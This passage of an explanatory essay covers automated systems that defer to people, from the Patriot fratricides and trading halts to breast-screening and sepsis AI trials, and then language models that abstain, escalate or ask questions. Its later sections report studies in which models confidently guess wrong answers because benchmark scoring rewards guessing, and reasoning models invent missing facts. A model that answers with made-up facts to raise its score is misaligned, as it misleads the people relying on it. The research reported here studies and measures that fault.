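The designers had to persuade pilots not to switch the system off. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. The system therefore acts only at the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. As a result, it almost never takes a useful decision away from the pilot. A mistaken activation usually interrupts the pilot for a few seconds with an uncomfortable pull-up, while a missed one destroys the aircraft and may kill the pilot.

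### The Patriot losses of 2003

Speed was also the argument for automating the Patriot, an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. But a launched missile can't be recalled. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The two cases differed in how much a person decided. In the first, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The aircraft's identification signal did not get through. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. The inquiry found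 that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A minute was long enough to approve a launch but not to check whether it was right. Waiting was dangerous too, because a real missile would have killed the crew. The person in the loop had very little information beyond the machine's classification, like the reviewers who see only the same data as the software.

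After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept launchers on standby to prevent a repeat. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. What looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The people involved thought they were preparing for a decision. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by default, without a further command.

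The US Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot's performance noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. Automatic fire might make sense during a mass missile attack, when nearly everything in the sky is hostile. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

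The ground collision system and Patriot both had deadlines that people could miss, but they differ in the quality of their evidence and the harm a false alarm can do. The ground collision system relies on mapped terrain, which doesn't move, and an unnecessary pull-up is harmless. With Patriot, an aircraft's identity can be doubtful, and an unnecessary launch can kill people.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges sometimes abstain on behalf of everyone by halting trading after a large fall in prices. During the halt, also called a circuit breaker, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers to give people time to take in the news and find money. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

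Some of the evidence that trading halts have a calming effect comes from 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the 2010 report by the two federal market regulators, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short to be useful to a person, but it was long enough for the automated systems that did much of the trading.

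The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended. The index never fell to the 13% level on those days. But on three of the four it closed lower than it had been when the halt began, and nobody knows how it would have moved without the halt.

The prospect of a halt can also speed up the fall that the halt is meant to interrupt. Investors who fear being unable to sell later have a reason to sell now, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a 1994 theoretical paper. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derive it from a model in which investors disagree about the market and trade with each other. In the model, prices become more volatile as they near the threshold,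 and a halt becomes more likely than it would be if nobody expected one.

In January 2016, for example, China introduced rules that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day, prices fell the remaining two points about seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later both limits were reached again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rules. The market might have fallen anyway, but the gap between the two thresholds was only two points, compared with six in the United States, and this gave anyone who wanted to sell a strong reason to hurry.

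The same can happen wherever people know the threshold and can act before reaching it. If customers learn that a bank holds every payment above 1,000, some will split a payment of 1,500 in two.

### Choosing the fallback in advance

Designers have to choose the system's response in advance, because nobody can design a good one in the second before a crash. In aviation, a pilot who loses radio contact follows a published procedure that sets the route and altitude, and controllers, who know the same procedure, keep other aircraft out of the way. The pilots and controller at Überlingen had no such shared procedure for TCAS. A bank could write down what happens to each type of payment when no analyst answers, and who may change that rule.

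A single fallback rarely suits every case. Pulling over makes sense for a car with a failing sensor, but it was disastrous after the Cruise collision, when a person was underneath the car. If the software can't tell which situation it is in, the designer should compare the fallbacks by how much harm each would do if it were the wrong choice. As far as anyone could tell at the time, the Cruise car would at worst have blocked a lane by staying put.

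Requests also need a time limit, after which the fallback takes effect. The limit should be the time until harm becomes unavoidable, minus the time the fallback needs. UN Regulation 157 works this way for planned events, where the demand must come early enough to leave the driver ten seconds to respond and the vehicle enough distance to brake.

Given a time limit, the bank can estimate how often the fallback will decide. The lone analyst who receives 8 payments an hour answers 37% of them more than 30 minutes after they arrive. With a 30-minute limit, the fallback would decide up to 37% of payments, or somewhat fewer if expired payments left the queue. If the bank described all the payments sent to the analyst as "reviewed by our analysts", it would be wrong about many of them.

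The system also needs a rule for late answers. If a remote agent approves a crossing and the message arrives 20 seconds later, a cyclist may have entered the junction by then. The system should discard an expired answer or check that the scene hasn't changed.

The system can often do something useful while it waits. UN Regulation 157 lets a car slow down during the ten seconds it gives the driver to respond. In Tempe, the software could have braked moderately and sounded the alert during the second it spent checking. Braking at 3 m/s² would have slowed the car by about 7 mph, and in a false alarm it would only have jolted the operator.

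A provisional step should leave the person's options open. Slowing down does this, and so does approving the first 30 of a fuel purchase while the bank texts the customer. Cruise's pull-over did not, because the car dragged the woman along the road before anyone could object. Provisional steps also need an end date, because a bank that freezes an account "pending review" without setting a date for the review has in effect closed the account without deciding to.

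## Evidence from medicine

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of deferral. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. They find cancer in about five to seven of every 1,000 women, so nearly all their readings are of healthy women. Radiologists are also scarce, so letting software handle the easy images is appealing.

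### CoDoC

Google DeepMind and Google Research developed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which decides whether to accept an existing AI model's reading of a medical image or defer to clinicians. CoDoC learns from three pieces of information about each past case: the model's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It does not use the images themselves, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

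From these facts, CoDoC estimates how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each score. Suppose that of 200 past cases with scores near 0.5, the model was right on 130 and the clinicians on 170. CoDoC should defer a new case with a similar score to the clinicians. If the model was right on 199 of 200 cases with scores near 0.02 and the clinicians on 196, CoDoC should accept the model's reading of a new case with a similar score. In practice, it accepts the model's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinicians when the score is in between.

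CoDoC applies the rule for a fallible reviewer, estimating both error rates from a single score. A hospital can therefore add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings. But CoDoC makes the same choice for any two patients with the same score, even if clinicians would read one image much better than the other.

On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, again without more missed cases. So a hospital can't assume that a deferral rule will improve the product it has bought.

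### What old records cannot show

These results come from a simulation on historical records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical. The clinicians had read the images in their usual mix, where cancer is rare. With CoDoC in use, they would see only the doubtful third of images and would know that the software had declined to decide on them. Both changes can affect how accurately clinicians read images, possibly for the better, but the records cannot show how large the effect would be.

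Records also miss some cancers. Doctors normally take a biopsy only if somebody suspects a tumour. If both readers cleared a woman who had cancer and the software would have recalled her, the cancer is in the records only if it was diagnosed later. Until then, the software's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

The scores can also change between the archive and the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five UK screening services. It detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the 39-month follow-up included cancers that appeared long after the screening. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data there differed enough from the archive that they had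 to recalibrate the threshold. A rule like CoDoC's, which depends entirely on the score, would need the same check at each new site.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in radiologists' actual work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

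*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software's settings should have put about a tenth of examinations in the top group, but only 7.2% ended up there. The software failed on 342 examinations, which then got the standard double reading. This is a good fallback because it adds one reading and leaves the woman no worse off than before the trial.

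Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the rate of interval cancers as the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

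| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate was more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly ruled this out. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. News reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the 12% as an established reduction, but the trial did not establish that the rate fell.

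The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the follow-up, doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from any difference due to chance, the other group probably had as many cancers as the AI group, but 65 had not yet been found. Some of these will be found at the next screening, and others might never have harmed anyone.

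Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers. If there had been 93, as in the control group, sensitivity would still have been 78%. More than half of the improvement over the control group's 73.8% therefore doesn't depend on fewer interval cancers.

There is some evidence that the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and such tumours are worth catching early. The AI group did not have more low-grade *in situ* cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, than the other group. Results from the next screening round should help settle the question.

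### A radiologist read every examination

In MASAI, the software decided no case itself, so its coverage was zero. The trial tested a way of allocating human effort, in which a second radiologist reads the riskiest 7% of examinations instead of all of them. The results do not support replacing radiologists, as Gommers told ecancer. If every examination keeps one reader, readings can fall by at most about half, so MASAI's 44% reduction was close to the limit.

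In the trial, the software gave 655 examinations its strongest warning, "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9%. If the warning had triggered recalls automatically, there would have been about 400 more, in addition to the 1,110 in the group screened with the software. The radiologists may have missed cancer in some of the women they did not recall, but they were clearly not just following the software.

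MASAI tested the routing together with the help that radiologists received, so their effects cannot be separated. Radiologists saw the risk score while they read, and for examinations scored 8 or above they turned on marks around suspicious areas at the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The extra cancers may have been detected mainly because of the scores and marks, while the routing reduced the workload.

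Other trials help a little. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by about 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest the difference could come from the software or from how radiologists used it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these two trials and a Korean one, but advises against using the average because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

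Some programmes already use this kind of routing. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that software in the Capital Region of Denmark has decided whether one or two readers examine each mammogram since November 2021. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, compared double reading with and without AI support in about 463,000 women. Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these gains, but the findings suggest that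 MASAI's results were not peculiar to its four Swedish sites.

### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, tested a design in which software would settle some cases alone. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, it included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the software, Transpara, rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, more than is possible with designs that keep one reader per examination. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found.

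ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way. This protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. The company sells Transpara and says regulators have not cleared the software for autonomous use.

The company reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The difference of 43 is larger than the about 30 extra cancers implied by the detection rates, so the counts may not cover the same cases. Neither count can include a cancer that both strategies missed and that had not yet been diagnosed.

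The study also allows a rough estimate of how many cancers would be found if one person read each low-risk examination. The AI strategy would have left about 19,900 examinations unread. It missed 11 cancers, 10 of which only one of the two standard readers had seen, so a single reader would have caught about six on average. Even if all 11 were among the unread examinations, a single reader would have needed about 3,300 readings per cancer found, compared with about 320 for standard double reading. A programme short of radiologists might well find more cancers by using that time elsewhere. If it has enough radiologists, it might still want a person to read these examinations, especially as women may object to a screening result that no human checked.

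*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that used AI to prompt extra human review. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious area marked. This design can catch mistakes that human readers make confidently, and it doesn't depend on the software abstaining at the right times. But it doesn't reduce the number of readings, so it suits a programme whose main problem is missed cancers.

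### Sepsis alerts

Most women in the Swedish programme have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, so it hardly matters if a second reading takes an extra day. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is more urgent, and hospitals try to start antibiotics within a few hours. An alert is useful only if it makes someone act sooner than they otherwise would. If nobody responds, the patient gets usual care, which means waiting until a doctor or nurse notices the problem.

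The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis and asks clinicians to evaluate each alert. A study across five hospitals monitored 590,736 patients and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

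The hospitals did not assign patients to prompt or slow confirmation at random, so the difference may have other causes. Suppose there are 100 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 100 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect, 13.3% of the promptly confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5% of the others, a difference of 4.2 percentage points, which is larger than the one in the study.

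The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which should remove some of this bias. But they could adjust only for what the records contained. A busy ward, for instance, might be slow to open alerts and slow at everything else. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and doesn't show how these patients would have done without TREWS.

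Scientific American adds that Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company that develops the system. This is a reason to want an independent randomised trial, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the sepsis warning system TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in two years. Clinicians evaluated 53% of them within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. About 8,500 alerts were still unanswered after three hours. A three-hour delay would matter little for a mammogram, but it could remove most of the benefit of an early sepsis warning. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

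### Why clinicians ignore some alerts

A widely used rival, the Epic Sepsis Model, performed much worse when independent researchers tested it. It identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to check about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023.

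Many of its correct alerts probably came too late to help. The commentary reports that the model picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from the doctors' suspicions. If a doctor has already ordered the tests, an accurate alert gives her no new information. A hospital that measured accuracy over the whole stay would miss this problem.

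In urgent care, lowering the alert threshold as a precaution can backfire. A lower threshold in screening adds readings, which the programme can count, but on a ward each extra false alarm also makes staff less likely to answer later alerts, including correct ones. The TREWS developers accepted some delay to avoid this. After feedback from clinicians, the version at one hospital alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction. A somewhat later alert that staff usually answer may save more lives than an earlier one they ignore.

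### Randomised evidence on time to treatment

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials that tested whether sepsis alerts speed up treatment in emergency departments. In the first, with 598 patients, a warning in the patient's record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

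The second trial took place in a Thai hospital where staff already gave antibiotics quickly. The alert raised the share of patients who got them within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but reduced the median time only from 50 to 46 minutes. An alert probably helps less where staff already act quickly. The pharmacist may also explain part of the larger gain in the first trial, having received the message directly and been able to help get the drug to the patient.

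Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their care, while the rest measured how well the software predicted sepsis. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management* combined 36 studies and estimated that alerts reduce mortality by 29%. But only six of these studies were randomised, and the estimate uses results from the other 30 as its starting point, so it may carry over their biases. The estimated reduction was 32% in emergency departments and only 10% in intensive care, where the data were compatible with no effect. This difference is consistent with alerts helping most where nobody is watching the patient closely.

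Doctors have even less time to treat a stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, they can remove it by passing a device through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of software that looks for these blockages on scans. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on in random order. The software sent an alert to the stroke team's phones within minutes of a scan.

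The time from a patient's arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). The time to treatment with clot-dissolving drugs and the length of hospital stay did not change. The analysis covered 243 patients who had the procedure, so it provides little evidence about the consequences of false alarms or about patients whose blockage the software missed.

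As a safeguard, radiologists still read the scan in the usual way, and nobody has to wait for the software. If the software misses a blockage, the patient should get roughly the same care as without it, as long as staff don't treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. A system that held the scan until it reached a confident result, or that replaced the usual reading, would risk losing time the patient needs for treatment.

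### Suppressing poor predictions

Hospitals could also reduce false alarms by hiding the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an "auditor", a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong or uncertain. If the auditor flags a prediction, the clinician doesn't see it and decides alone.

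The study used emergency department records from two hospitals for two tasks. In the triage task, the model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In the discharge task, it predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. A simulated clinician changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome. For patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, the clinician always accepted such a warning. For other patients, the clinician had a 20% chance of accepting it.

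The table gives results for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of the hospitals. Each figure is an AUROC, which here means the chance of ranking a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not.

| | Triage | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.868 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.772 | 0.905 |
| Clinicians who see every prediction | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians with the best auditor | 0.784 | 0.914 |

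On discharge decisions, where clinicians were better than the AI, seeing every prediction lowered their accuracy to the AI's level, but with the auditor they were more accurate than they were alone. On triage, where the AI was better, the auditor reduced the benefit of seeing its predictions. At the other hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, even the best auditor left clinicians slightly worse at discharge decisions than they were alone (0.917 compared with 0.927). A hospital would therefore need to know whether clinicians or the AI are better at a task before deciding to hide any predictions.

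These results depend heavily on the simulated clinicians. Because they accept every warning about an elderly patient, right or wrong, a weak AI is bound to mislead them and an auditor is bound to look useful. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and got similar results, but they did not test removing or changing the clinicians' rules. They also acknowledge a problem with the records. If a clinician rated a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevented the crisis, that rating counts as a mistake in the data.

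Real clinicians would also notice when the AI gives no prediction. If they take this to mean that the patient is fine, they may overlook someone for whom the AI could not make a reliable prediction. The hospital could reduce this risk by displaying "no reliable prediction" instead of a blank space, and a trial with real clinicians could test whether that works.

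## Language models and agents: answer, ask or proceed

A hospital system can display "no reliable prediction" when its prediction is doubtful. A language model, which generates text in response to a request, can reply "I don't know", but it often gives a specific wrong answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

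### Why guessing raises a model's score

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from the rest of the text. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

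The second stage could teach the model to express uncertainty. But developers judge models mostly by tests that give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses and, on average, scores 70 with 30 wrong answers. A ranking by score puts the model that guesses first, although most users would probably prefer the one that abstains.

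*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs.

### A stated confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

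p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore does best by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point if t is 50%, 3 points if t is 75% and 9 points if t is 90%.

With a target of 75%, the model that guesses would score 70 − (30 × 3) = −20, while the one that abstains would still score 60. With a target of 20%, the penalty is a quarter of a point, and the model that guesses would score 62.5. Guessing is the right choice here because a 25% chance of being right is above the target.

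This is Chow's rule with c equal to 1 − t. Stating the target tells the model how bad an error is, which varies from one use to another. An examiner can also ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model abstains more as the target rises.

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the tests developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for false answers would not outweigh all the others. But a penalty only creates an incentive to abstain when unsure, so a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer too many questions.

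Training can create the same problem if it rewards only right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that such rewards often make calibration worse. Its alternative requires the model to state a confidence q with each answer. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty called the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average penalty is smallest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

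This method improved accuracy and calibration. The reward does not train a model to abstain, but other software can compare the model's stated confidence with a deferral threshold.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no good answer, however capable the model. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary facts, while others rested on a false premise, concerned something nobody knows or required more recent information than the model had.

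Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all of these questions in one dataset to almost none in a medical one. Model size made little difference, even between the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too often.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two such models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made them abstain even less. When a question lacked necessary facts, they often invented them and gave a definite answer, even after noting their uncertainty in the working.

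Another model, released at several stages of its training, got worse at abstaining in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This suggests that the reward was a cause, which fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, because a model gets nothing for abstaining when only correct answers earn a reward.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models lack a basic ability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) instead reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Two findings support the second view: models express uncertainty in their written reasoning, and a carefully worded instruction made them abstain more often. If models already have part of this ability, better rewards in training might teach them to use it.

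An AI judge classified each reply as abstaining or not, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Two studies from 2026 include newer models but test decisions and actions instead of unanswerable questions.

### Act or escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on four kinds of decision, using records of what people did. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. After each prediction, the model had to act on it or escalate to a person.

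By Chow's rule, the model should act when its chance of being right is above

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. The formula has no term for the reviewer's mistakes because the recorded human decision counts as the right answer. A model that matches a lender's past decision on a loan is scored as correct even if the lender was wrong.

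DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied an accuracy figure with each case to separate each model's willingness to act from its confidence. For example, they told the model that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and called this its implicit threshold. The table's last column gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be right.

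| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that a straight-line fit predicts the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the models were given no information about how bad an error is compared with a review. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini without changing any settings, its system would go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as a review to treating it as about twice as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

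The researchers then withheld the accuracy figures. They inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. This estimate exceeded the true accuracy for 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. But the method attributes every difference in escalation to confidence, so a model that escalated loans for another reason, such as training to be careful about credit, would look underconfident about them.

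DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold. They told the models that an error costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model chose the lower-cost option, whether that was acting or escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
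| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its choices did not improve. It used the costs well only when it could reason about them.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, worked best. The examples showed Qwen how to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4, for instance, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. After fine-tuning, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not part of the training.

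That success depended on the supplied accuracy figure. Without it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it the rule but not its own accuracy, which a company would have to measure on past cases, much as conformal prediction does.

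None of the eight models is among today's most capable, so their thresholds may not apply to current systems. The finding that thresholds differ widely and unpredictably is more useful, because a company can run the same test on the model it plans to use.

### Asking about the task

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing records or sending messages. Its mistakes can accumulate because later steps build on earlier ones. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of introducing a wrong assumption, there is a 39% chance of at least one. Asking a question at the start can prevent many wasted steps, but only if the answer would change what the agent does.

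Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, base their rule on that condition. They define the value of support as the probability that help from a person or a tool, such as a database, would materially improve the agent's output. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting missed support, the share of cases where help would have improved the output but the agent did not ask. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support is above a threshold.

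The system has to ask for help to find out whether the help is useful, so the algorithm also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold for asking. If it asks in 5% of these cases, it counts each answer 20 times to represent the similar cases where it did not ask.

The method was tested on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and planning for a household robot. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it asked for help far less often than the model did when left to decide for itself, and it missed about as many useful opportunities to ask, or fewer. Many of the model's own requests must therefore have been unnecessary.

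Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks questions in ordinary use. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for missing passwords or access.

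The agent asked more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that its uncertainty influenced when it asked, at least to some extent. But the data do not show whether it asked at the right moments, and Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the reasons.

### Stopping partway

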